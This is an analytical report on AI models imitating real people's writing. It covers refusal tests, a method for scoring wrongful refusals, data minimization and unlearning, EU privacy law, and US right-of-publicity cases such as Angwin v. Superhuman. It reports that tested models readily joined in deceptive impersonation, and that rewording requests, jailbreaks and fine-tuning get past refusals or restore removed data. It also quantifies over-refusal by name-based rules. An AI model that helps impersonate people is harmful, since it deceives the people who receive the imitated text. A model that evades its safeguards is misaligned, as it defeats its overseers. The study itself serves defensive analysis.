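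Whether a model refuses also depends on the task. Averaged over all the models and tasks, models refused the Adolf Hitler persona most often, at a rate of only 12.09%. GPT-4 Turbo did answer as real politicians in the *Question Time* study. Giving a plausible answer in a debate may be less likely to trigger a refusal than rating agreement with racist statements.

Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested in IMPersona readily went along with deceptive impersonation.

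Tests of whether models follow their developers' rules in general are more recent, but they don't measure impersonation separately. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 prompts for each rule in documents published by three developers, and had a model from the same developer judge whether the answers followed the rule. By this measure, Anthropic's model followed the rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is hard to compare with the others because it is based on the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The percentages also don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers.

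*SpecEval* also shows how a literal reading of a rule can produce a wrong score. OpenAI's document called for only generic advice in emergencies, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A judge applying a rule against "impersonation" could similarly mark a model down for writing a labelled parody. OpenAI has since released its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). These tests raise the same question of who checks the judge's scores.

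How testers count refusals also affects the result. Luz de Araujo and Roth searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. That works for a short apology, but it would count ChatGPT's Steinbeck reply as a refusal even though it included a 750-word story. Testers should separately record outright refusals, substitutes, imitations with a caveat, and plain imitations.

### Scoring harmful and legitimate requests together

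A model that refuses everything will refuse 100% of harmful requests. A fair score must therefore also include the share of legitimate requests that the model wrongly refuses. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a simple summary:

score = share of harmful requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

A model scores zero if it refuses every request or none, and about zero if it refuses at random, no matter how often.

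Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests, such as one for an email in a chief executive's name asking for a payment. In 60, the user names the target, and in the other 40, the user pastes samples of the target's writing without a name. The tester also writes 100 legitimate requests. Of these, 25 are for drafts in the user's own style. The other 75 name a real person, with 25 each for labelled political parodies, exercises for a creative writing class, and history lessons in which pupils question a dead leader.

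One possible rule is to refuse any imitation of a named real person. Another is to refuse when the request suggests that someone will be misled about who wrote the text. The results for the second rule are invented:

| Rule | Harmful refused | Legitimate refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuse any named real person | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| Refuse apparent deception | 55% | 6% | +49 |

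The rule about names stops slightly more harmful requests than the rule about deception, but it scores worse than a model refusing at random, because most of the legitimate requests name somebody and many of the harmful ones don't.

The score treats harmful and legitimate requests as equally common, although in real use most requests are probably legitimate. If 2% are harmful, 10,000 requests include 200 harmful ones and 9,800 legitimate ones. The rule about names would refuse 120 harmful requests and 7,350 legitimate ones, while the rule about deception would refuse 110 harmful requests and 588 legitimate ones. The rule about names would stop ten more harmful requests but wrongly refuse 6,762 more legitimate ones. It is the better rule only if stopping one harmful request matters more than avoiding about 676 wrong refusals.

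Even under the better rule, 588 of the 698 refusals (84%) are mistakes, which is a good reason not to close accounts over a single refused request. A milder response, such as asking who will receive the text or adding a label, would inconvenience legitimate users less.

A test this small also leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 6 wrong refusals out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%, or about 220 to 1,230 wrong refusals per 10,000 requests.

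A user can also reword a refused request and try again. If each wording had an independent 45% chance of getting past the rule about deception, about 83% of harmful users (1 − 0.55³) would succeed within three attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because users learn from each refusal and some requests are hard to disguise. The tester should therefore let people reword the harmful requests several times and report how many succeed.

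The tester has to decide which requests are legitimate before running the test, preferably with help from people who didn't write the rule. They will disagree about some requests. For example, a novelist might object to a writing exercise in her style that a teacher considers ordinary. Counting that exercise as harmful would make ChatGPT's current behaviour look much better.

### What refusal cannot reach

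Refusing requests that name a person mainly keeps users from drawing on what the model has memorized about that person, so it matters most for famous authors. Users can still access some of that knowledge, though. Hajdari notes that describing an author's style without naming the author may work.

Most of these limits don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The user writes the system instructions, and there is no company filter or account to close. Only the trained refusals remain, and the user can weaken those by training the model further. The best imitations in IMPersona came from open-weight models, so refusals by ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't have affected them. A company that rents out computers for fine-tuning could check what its customers upload, but someone with suitable hardware doesn't need one.

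Requests that include writing samples without naming their author are a problem even for companies that control their models completely. For example, a user might paste thirty text messages and ask for another in the same style, to tell a friend that Saturday doesn't work. The person who wrote the messages might ask for this because her hands hurt, but someone who had stolen her phone could send the identical request. The company can't tell from the request which of them sent it, because the thief deceives the friend only later, by sending the message.

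A model could try to work out who wrote the samples. Recent models can often do this, as Desai and colleagues' test with conference reviews showed, so this check might protect people with a large public record. It would do little for Marta, whose writing isn't public. The model would also have to routinely identify who wrote the text that users paste, including text that was kept anonymous for good reason.

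A writing assistant could instead take its samples only from messages sent from an account the user has logged in to. The company would then have some evidence that the style belongs to the user, without having to recognise anyone. This would stop a stranger who had copied some of Marta's texts, but not someone using her unlocked phone.

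## Limiting imitation by reducing personal data

A model that refuses to imitate a person still has whatever it stored about them in its weights. Developers can also practise data minimization, which means collecting, training on and keeping only the personal data they need for a purpose. They can do this at several points, from downloading web pages to handling the messages that users connect to a finished product. Most of these measures target contact details and other private facts, so a model could still write like a particular novelist even after losing every phone number it has seen.

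### Collecting less

If a developer never collects someone's writing, its models can't learn style or facts from it. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits such collection. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the regulation applied consistently across countries, adopted draft guidance on web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In the draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the board notes that people often don't know their data is being scraped.

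According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm's summary, developers generally can't rely on consent for large-scale scraping. They need a "legitimate interest" instead, and must publish detailed privacy notices and let people opt out before collection. The European Data Protection Board's earlier *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists three requirements for relying on a legitimate interest. First, the interest must be lawful and real, such as building a chatbot. Second, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it. Third, the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Data minimization is part of the second requirement, because regulators consider whether the amount of personal data is proportionate.

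To honour an opt-out from Marta, a developer would have to find the text by or about her. Searching for her name would find the newspaper interview, but not her unsigned comments on a local forum. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask scrapers to stay away, but Marta doesn't control the newspaper's file. A novelist has a similar problem, because reviews, quotations and pirated copies of her work appear on many sites she doesn't own.

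### Filtering out contact details

Developers can also delete personal details from text they have already collected. Subramani and colleagues report that few do this, and that those who do tend to use pattern matching, which looks for strings formatted like an email address or a phone number. Programs that use a trained model to recognize personal information are slightly more accurate but far too slow for collections the size of a training set.

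Subramani and colleagues ran their own improved patterns over the Pile, the public training dataset where they had measured memorization. They checked a sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Type | Matches | Estimated real items | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
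| The same, with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

A filter that deleted every string formatted like an ordinary phone number would remove three or four harmless strings for each real number. One such string is 2147483647, which often appears in computer code and begins with 214, a Dallas area code.

The researchers checked only what the patterns found, so nobody knows how many real items the patterns missed. The phone patterns cover only North America and would miss a Hull phone number. No pattern of this kind would catch "my sister Jean has me over every Saturday", which is much more useful to someone imitating Marta than her phone number. Filtering contact details therefore removes a narrow set of facts and has no effect on style.

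### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so developers remove extra copies before training. A program can find exact copies by comparing short codes computed from each document, and near-copies by measuring how many word sequences two documents share. According to Staufer, removing these copies reduces memorization significantly.

Removing duplicates should affect quotations most, because a famous speech may appear word for word on thousands of pages. It has less effect on facts that people retell in their own words. A program looking for copies would leave most of the paraphrased biographies from which the *Hubble* models learned so well. It would also leave one copy of each of a novelist's books, so the model could still learn her style.

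### Limiting what training can store

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, suggest differential privacy as one way to keep users from getting at personal data. During training, the developer caps how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise. This gives a mathematical guarantee:

P(R | D) ≤ e^ε × P(R | D′) + δ

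Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the probability of any result of training, such as a model that completes a sentence with a particular person's address. The developer sets the limit by choosing ε and a very small allowance δ. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, including the example can make the result at most e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. If ten examples concern the same person, the limit for all ten together rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, so a guarantee for single examples gives little protection to a prolific author.

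A developer could instead treat all of one person's texts as a single unit. The guarantee would then limit everything the model could learn from those texts, including style as well as facts. This has considerable disadvantages, because the noise makes the model less accurate, the developer has to know who wrote each text, and a biography of the novelist would count as the biographer's text.

Staufer notes that memorization increases with each pass through the data, so developers can also train for fewer passes. The *Hubble* results suggest putting sensitive text early in training, so that the model can forget it as training continues. But later training can make earlier text recoverable again, which is one of several ways one person's data can affect another's.

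### When one person's data exposes another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied how adding or removing someone's data affects other people. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia passages, each address once, and fine-tuned models on those passages. Most experiments used GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights. They then prompted each model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and counted how many of the inserted addresses appeared in its output.

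The model reproduced some addresses only after it had trained on later text that resembled them. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. They found 177 such addresses. After they deleted the later text containing matching names and repeated that stage of training, the model had memorized only 10 of them.

One experiment tested the effect of adding data by training ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on the same 10% plus another 10%, and so on. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. More importantly, the first 10% leaked more when other people's addresses were added, by a factor of up to about 7.5. In 41 of 45 comparisons between models, the same addresses leaked more from the model trained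 on more data. These comparisons reuse the same ten models, so the very small published p-value overstates the certainty, but the pattern is consistent.

Removing some addresses from the training data led the model to reveal others. The researchers deleted every address that a model had produced, trained the original model again without them, and repeated the same prompts. New addresses appeared, and it took four rounds of deletion and retraining before none did. Deleting a random 10% of addresses also exposed more new ones than retraining on unchanged data did, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result. The first model had already come close to memorizing the newly exposed addresses.

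These findings are compatible because having less personal data in training can reduce the total number of leaks while exposing a few people whose data was safe before. A developer who retrains after deletion requests should therefore test again for leaks of everyone's data, including that of people who made no request. It is unknown whether style behaves similarly, for example whether removing one novelist's books would make another easier to imitate, because the experiment involved only email addresses.

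### Unlearning and editing

Researchers call deleting data and retraining without it exact unlearning. For a large model this is seldom practical, since Nolte and colleagues put the energy alone at up to several million dollars. Most research is therefore on approximate methods, which change the finished model. A common one trains it a little further to minimize

loss = error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

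Lowering this total trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well. λ sets how much forgetting counts toward the total. If λ is too high, the model loses abilities that the developer wanted to keep. Editing methods are narrower, since they look for the weights most involved in recalling one fact, such as where somebody was born, and change those.

Both approaches require a list of what to forget, and Staufer's test for facts associated with a name is meant to help produce one. Removal requests to search engines are easier to specify because people can give a web address. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove addresses from its results, 84% of them from private individuals. Nearly half of the requests fall into categories, such as professional information or things the person wrote, where Google approves only 3.4% to 34.4%.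 If AI developers judged requests the same way, they would often refuse to remove people's own writing, from which a model learns most about their style.

Two influential tests of unlearning appeared in 2024. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 invented authors, each described in 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Because no other training text mentions these authors, a second model fine-tuned without the ones to be forgotten shows how the first should behave after unlearning. None of the methods in the original study made the model forget effectively. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) uses real public figures instead. It tests whether the model can still produce facts about them, using fill-in-the-blank items, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts, and checks for signs that particular texts were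 in the training data.

RWKU is closer than TOFU to a real removal request, because facts about a celebrity come from many documents seen throughout training. But it has no equivalent of TOFU's second model, since nobody has trained the same model without data about the celebrity. According to Staufer, RWKU also covers only high-profile people and a narrow range of facts, such as occupation and date of birth.

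Both tests measure knowledge of facts, and TOFU's invented authors have biographies but no novels to imitate. Unlearning a real author's complete works might weaken style imitation, but the model would still learn some of the style from parodies and quotations elsewhere in the training data. A developer who says a model has unlearned an author's style should run the name-only writing test before and after unlearning, and compare both results with the zero-sample baseline.

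### Whether removed knowledge returns

Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J 6B, a small open model, to give the US president's surname as Macron instead of Trump. The edited model gave the new name in response to the original wording and still answered an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower correctly, but it answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in another way. This single example on an old model doesn't show how often edits fail, but it shows why a test needs several wordings.

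In a 2025 review of the research, Staufer concluded that people can often recover supposedly removed information through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) or relearning. In relearning, further training on a small amount of related text also brings back other removed knowledge. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuning brought back suppressed book passages in much the same way.

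That is a particular problem for limiting imitation because fine-tuning on a person's writing is one of the best ways to imitate them. An imitator who fine-tunes a model to improve its style might unintentionally restore facts that had been removed. Exact unlearning avoids this problem because the model has no traces of the removed facts to relearn from, but the imitator's training text can still supply the facts directly.

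### Blocking a name

A developer can also stop a name from appearing in the output without changing the weights, as ChatGPT's name filter did in 2024. This can prevent false claims about a person, but it does little to limit imitation, because people rarely put their full names in their own messages. A filter for Marta's name would let through an imitated message such as "cant sat, at jeans". Also blocking her name in requests would leave the same gaps as refusing requests that name her.

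A filter can instead compare replies with a store of protected text and block any that contain long matches. It would catch quotations from a novelist's books, but not new sentences in her style or facts restated in different words.

### When a model is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nolte and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that this includes subjective as well as objective information, so a stored opinion can count as personal data, just like a stored address. If a model's weights are personal data, keeping, sharing or running the model needs a legal basis, and people may have rights over what it stores about them.

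Two regulators have argued that language models don't contain personal data. The Danish authority compared AI models to statistical reports, which contain conclusions drawn from data about people but not the data itself. Hamburg's commissioner argued that training turns text into abstract probabilities linking pieces of words. Nolte and colleagues reply that the storage format is irrelevant, since nobody can read a person's face directly from the bytes of a JPEG file either. Unlike a statistical report, a model can produce details about someone in response to their name, and those details can be personal data even if they aren't fully accurate.

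The EDPB took a position between these in December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training text and that users could obtain such data through their queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Nolte and colleagues infer from this that most such models are personal data, but the board left national regulators to decide case by case.

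The evidence on memorization fits the board's position better than either general claim. Models clearly store facts about famous people, which would probably make a large chatbot fail the test, but it may not store anything recoverable about Marta.

The board also considered how unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the model still contains personal data and the same developer runs it, the effect depends on the circumstances. If another company runs it, that company should have checked how the developer obtained the data. This would apply to a start-up that builds a memorial chatbot on somebody else's model. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

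As far as the published guidance shows, no ruling since then has settled the question for language models. In September 2025 the EU's highest court decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about data from which an organisation had removed names. It held that such data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because some recipients may have no realistic way to identify the people. The EDPB took the ruling into account in new guidelines on anonymisation, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), an announcement by Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The ruling could help a company that runs a model and has no way to recover names, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that produces facts in response to a name.

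### What erasure and correction can require

People can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and, in some circumstances, for data to be erased. But a developer can't look up a person in the model's weights and delete the entry. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the EDPB admits in its draft scraping guidelines that a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned, and criticizes the board for not always adjusting its requirements accordingly.

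Nolte and colleagues reject the argument that a right lapses because it is hard to carry out, but they accept that some companies may be able to filter the output instead of removing data from the model. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, also mentions stronger output filters and restrictions on prompts in its account of the draft guidelines. The consultation on the draft ended on October 30, 2026. Staufer objects to filters because the content stays in the model and may still leak. Users of open-weight models can also run them without a filter.

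Correcting personal data can make a model better at imitating someone. If a model places Marta's sister in Leeds and the developer corrects this to Hull, an imitation of Marta becomes more convincing to her friends. Erasure is therefore a better request than correction for someone worried about impersonation. Editing in a false value, as in the experiment with the president's name, is not a safe substitute for erasure because it creates inaccurate personal data.

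Neither right obviously applies to style. A writing style can identify someone, so a style that a model has learned might count as information relating to that person. But before ordering its erasure, a regulator would need a way to distinguish the author's influence on the model from that of similar writers.

### Messages from people who never agreed

Marta's friend could install OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, released in August 2026, and make years of her texts searchable without telling her. The plugin can also analyze the archive and summarize the user's relationships and topics of conversation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*. Those texts would be good material for imitating Marta, although the public objections have mostly been about privacy.

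Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared the plugin to spyware because the other people in a conversation never learn that ChatGPT has access to it. Apple's encryption protects messages in transit, but the plugin reads them after they arrive. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the comparison "a little too strong", since the plugin is off by default and needs several permissions from the user, but he still saw a significant risk. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* adds that contacts could always take screenshots and store them elsewhere, so people have always had to trust those they write to.

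A screenshot can expose a single embarrassing message much as software with access to the chat can, but the comparison is weaker for imitation. Photographing ten years of chat would take a person a very long time, while software can search it in response to one request. That search can also find the passages that would make a false message believable.

By default, OpenAI keeps message content on the Mac. But Sataua reports that if the user saves the ChatGPT conversation to the cloud, any messages in it are saved there too and may inform ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. Even when the messages are stored locally, OpenAI still processes the conversation with ChatGPT, so not all of the processing happens on the Mac.

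OpenAI's rules on training depend on where the data comes from. In its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, the company promises not to train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, with exceptions such as conversations that users submit as feedback. *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, a help page older than the plugin, says OpenAI may use individual users' content to improve its models unless they opt out. Marta can't change her friend's opt-out setting, and wouldn't know that she needed to.

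By default, the user must also approve each message and its recipients before it is sent, but can waive this for a particular chat, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*. OpenAI's guide lists a known fault that may stop the confirmation from appearing during tasks with full access. Employers can disable the plugin for their staff. These controls help prevent unwanted messages in the user's name, but they don't limit what the user can learn from other people's messages.

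Wellyanto and colleagues argue that messaging services should control access to messages, because they can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. This would be a better safeguard than a setting in ChatGPT, which only the user sees, but it wouldn't cover copies already saved on a computer.

The GDPR may not help Marta against her friend, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption puts private correspondence outside the regulation but doesn't permit every use. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means of processing the messages.

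### When the user supplies the texts

Filtering, deduplication and unlearning can only remove information from the training data or the weights. A user who pastes thirty of Marta's messages into a prompt supplies her style and some of the facts again, and the model can use them without having stored anything about her. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated their lead author this way, without fine-tuning.

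Removing all of a person's data from the training set would therefore change almost nothing for Marta, because it contained hardly any of her writing. It could matter much more for a novelist whom the model can imitate when given only her name, but only until a user uploads one of her books. To stop a model from using such samples, a developer would have to weaken its general ability to follow an example, which people also rely on for letters, translations and drafts in their own style.

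A developer can instead remove personal details from the prompt before it reaches the model. Staufer lists this among the methods that need no access to the weights. With Marta's messages, a program might replace "Jean" and "Hull" with blanks, which would keep some facts from the model. The lower-case letters, the missing apostrophes and the kiss would remain, and the user could put the names back afterwards.

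## Limiting imitation through the right of publicity and related law

A user can get around most refusals and nearly all data removal by pasting someone's messages into a prompt. The law can still apply, because it governs what people do with an imitation, however they made it. In the United States, the most relevant law is usually the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (Authors Alliance, 2026) describes an early case in which Abigail Roberson sued two companies for using her portrait on advertising posters without her consent. New York's highest court rejected her claim in 1902, and the state legislature banned such uses the following year.

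Each state has its own version of the right. California and New York matter most here, because the best-known rulings on imitation applied California law and a federal court in New York has the main lawsuit over AI-written text.

### What a claimant must show

California offers two overlapping claims, one under Civil Code section 3344 (text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*) and one under common law, which judges develop through their rulings. In New York, living people have only a statutory claim. Section 50 of the statute makes the forbidden use a misdemeanor, and section 51 lets the person sue. Romer-Friedman and Berman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for the journalist Julia Angwin, quotes both sections.

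| | California section 3344 | California common law | New York sections 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Identity | Name, portrait, picture, likeness, voice |
| Forbidden use | Knowing use on or in goods, or to advertise or sell goods or services | Use to the defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise | Use within the state for advertising or trade |
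| Consent needed | Prior consent | Consent | Written consent |
| Harm | Damages for injury, with a $750 minimum | Claimant must show injury | Court can stop the use and award damages for injury |

Under section 3344, the claimant can also recover the profits from the use, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees. In New York, a jury can add exemplary damages to punish a defendant who acted knowingly.

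None of these laws requires the imitation to be good, so a claimant doesn't have to show that the product resembled their work or that anyone mistook it for theirs.

### News, art and parody

Free speech limits the right of publicity, which is why people can publish unauthorized biographies. California's Section 3344 requires no consent for uses in news, public affairs, sports coverage or political campaigns. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that in New York, news, commentary, satire and creative works generally don't count as advertising or trade. If a use does count, a defendant without written consent is liable.

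California courts apply a transformative-use test, which the state's supreme court adopted in 2001 in *Comedy III Productions v. Saderup*. An artist had sold lithographs and T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had added "significant creative elements" or mainly sold the comedians' likeness. It considered the images "literal, conventional depictions" and ruled against him.

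This test favours inaccurate portrayals over accurate ones, provided the differences are creative. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court refused to protect a video game whose realistic avatars of a rock band performed songs, which is what the band was famous for. The same problem applies to a chatbot that answers questions just as a well-known columnist would. A comic novel about the columnist running a lighthouse is much safer. Dull or mistaken answers probably wouldn't help the chatbot's maker, since dullness and mistakes are not creative elements.

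The person's importance to the work also matters. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* describes *Hara v. Netflix*, decided in March 2026. A drag performer claimed that a character in one short scene of a ten-episode series used her likeness. A California appeals court ruled for Netflix on free-speech grounds and ordered the lower court to grant Netflix's motion to strike the claim.

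### Recognizable without a name

In California, an imitation can count as a use of someone's identity even if it doesn't include their name. After Bette Midler declined to sing one of her songs for a 1980s Ford television advertisement, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The advertisement did not use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that section 3344 did not apply, because "voice" in the statute meant Midler's own voice. But it allowed a common-law claim because the advertiser had deliberately imitated a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

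The same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung's advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on that show, sued. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but that under common law a jury could find that Samsung had used her identity.

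Schneider warns companies that copying a recognizable person's writing style is legally risky even if the person isn't named, because courts have acted against uses that clearly pointed to one individual. For example, an advertisement for a writing tool might offer the style of "Maine's king of horror" over a picture of a clown in a drain. Most readers would recognize Stephen King, and he would have a plausible claim.

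Writing style alone is much less likely to be enough to support a claim. A familiar song helped identify Midler, and a game board helped identify White. Both cases also involved advertisements, which get weaker free-speech protection than stories. In the statutes, "voice" means the sound of a person's voice, not their writing style. The legal scholar Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, argues that the law should leave room for writing in another person's style if nobody is confused about who wrote or endorsed the text. No published US ruling appears to have treated writing style alone as a person's identity.

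Text can infringe the right of publicity if the seller uses a person's name, and perhaps if other clues make the person unmistakable. A high score on an authorship test would not show that customers would recognize the person from those clues, because a program may recognize a writer when no customer would. A more relevant test would be to show customers the product without any name and ask whom, if anyone, it brings to mind.

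### Why copyright leaves style free

Copyright protects the particular way an author has expressed something in written or otherwise recorded words. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts, so anyone may use a way of writing, such as a preference for short sentences and unreliable narrators. If the first author to write that way could own it, later writers would need permission to work in a genre.

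An author who sues for copying must show substantial similarity between protected parts of the two works. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports on a freelance artist who claimed that the publisher had used AI to make covers derived from his art. A New York federal judge recently dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity. The same requirement applies to prose.

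Copyright matters when imitation becomes copying. The Amazon reviews that Gemini 3 Pro wrote reused whole sentences and a joke from the samples in the prompt. A novel that copied an author's text this way could infringe even if it didn't use the author's name. Testers can therefore use the overlap count to check a style score and to find passages for a lawyer to review. Whether developers may train on books without permission is a separate question, and a ruling against them would not protect style itself.

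The federal Copyright Act also overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If a novelist sued under state law because a model had written a book much like hers, without using her name, the defendant would probably argue that hers was really a copyright claim. A claim over the use of her name is less likely to be overridden because, as Rothman notes, copyright law doesn't treat a name or identity as a work of authorship.

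### The name matters more than the quality

The law can therefore treat a poor imitation more harshly than a perfect one. Suppose several companies use models to imitate the same living novelist without her consent:

| Product | Quality of imitation | Her publicity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Writing advice sold under her name | Poor | Strong |
| Chatbot sold under her name | Excellent | Strong |
| Novel in her style, with no reference to her | Excellent | Weak |
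| The same novel, with advertisements that clearly point to her | Excellent | Possible in California |
| Openly labelled parody of her | Either | Weak |

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, fine-tuned models usually imitated authors' styles better than skilled human writers did. If a publisher sold such an imitation without the author's name on it, the right of publicity would probably give her no remedy, even if readers bought it instead of her books. She could sue if the publisher put her name on a text, even one that didn't resemble her work.

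This makes sense if the purpose of the right of publicity is to let people decide what they lend their name to. But the right does not protect an author from competition by close imitations. A law that protected against this would need a way to decide when two styles are too similar, and authorship tests often give conflicting results on that question.

### Angwin v. Superhuman

Julia Angwin's lawsuit is about advice that was sold under her name and that she considers poor. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly, whose parent company is now called Superhuman, introduced a feature called Expert Review for customers paying $12 a month. When a customer submitted a text, the program displayed a message that it was finding experts to review it, followed by a line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a short biography of her.

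Brief comments appeared beside passages under the expert's name. Those attributed to Angwin included "Sharpen the opening" and "Frame legal stakes succinctly". Clicking a comment produced a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and another button inserted an example into the text. The other experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and hundreds of journalists, academics and editors. Angwin alleges that Grammarly did not tell any of them that it was using their names.

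She learned about it from *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, a March 9, 2026 article by Newton, another of the supposed experts. Two days later she sued in federal court in New York on behalf of herself and everyone else in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent.

Her lawyers make four claims, three of them under the laws in the first table above. The fourth, unjust enrichment, is an alternative in case those fail, and would make Superhuman give up what it gained at the experts' expense. She also wants an order against further violations. Her lawyers say more than $5 million is at stake, which is the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, not an estimate of her own loss.

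Angwin's theory of harm doesn't depend on a close imitation. She alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work to infer what advice she would give, and that it may have inferred wrongly. A user who got a bad grade after following the advice might blame her. In a newspaper essay that Authors Alliance quotes, she described a suggestion to replace a factual sentence with a story about a made-up person. She wrote that for a journalist this was "a deception that could end my career".

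Superhuman disabled Expert Review on the day she sued, according to Schneider. Authors Alliance quotes the company as saying it would redesign the feature to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented". Withdrawing the feature limits further harm but doesn't cancel a claim for past use.

The company's main defence so far is that it was referring to the experts, not speaking for them. Newton quotes a notice that references to experts were "for informational purposes only". In an interview quoted in The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, argued that people should get attribution when someone uses their work. But a model had written the comments as new text, so the attribution credited Angwin with something she hadn't written. Mehrotra's argument would be a good answer if Grammarly had quoted her published advice on writing.

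A notice could help against a claim that users were misled, but the publicity claims depend on consent, which a notice to customers doesn't provide. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) describes the central issue as what happens when a person's identity becomes part of what a company sells. Here, the names were a visible part of a paid feature. Authors Alliance thinks Angwin has a good chance of winning and that Superhuman probably lacks a free-speech defence. Rothman also considers Angwin's case strong if the allegations are true.

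The California claims are less secure than the New York one, because Angwin lives in New York. Her lawyers rely on California law for the whole class because Superhuman has its headquarters in San Francisco and, they allege, built the tool there. Schneider notes that most courts instead apply the law of the home state of the person whose identity was used. If the judge does so, Angwin will still have her New York claim, but other experts may need to rely on the laws of many states. That would make it harder to try their claims together.

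The choice of law also affects how much money is at stake. For 500 experts, California's minimum of $750 each would total $375,000, a small sum for a company that says it earns $700 million a year. Any large award would have to be based on the experts' actual losses or the profits from using their names. Those profits are hard to calculate because the same $12 subscription also paid for tone adjustment and plagiarism checks.

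The case is before Judge John Koeltl. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the March filing but no ruling, so the legal arguments above remain untested.

### Other suits over AI imitations

The motivational speaker Tony Robbins has also sued over written imitation, by chatbots on the website YesChat that used his name. A chatbot that gives advice as Robbins is a persona imitation, and his name is the obvious reason to choose it over another chatbot. A court would find it easier to decide whether the name was part of the product here than with a grammar checker that has many other features.

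*Young v. NeoCortext* has produced more case law, although it concerns faces. NeoCortext's Reface app let users put their own faces on celebrities' bodies in pictures and videos. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued on behalf of himself and other Californians pictured in the app's collection. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), NeoCortext argued that copyright law overrode his claim and that the altered images were transformative. The trial court refused to dismiss the case.

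In December 2024, a federal appeals court agreed that copyright did not override Young's claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reports. The ruling allowed the case to continue but didn't decide whether the app had infringed. Young had also argued that the watermarks on face-swapped images served as advertising. If that argument succeeds, it could also matter for free chatbots, since a free imitation of a celebrity may exist mainly to sell a subscription.

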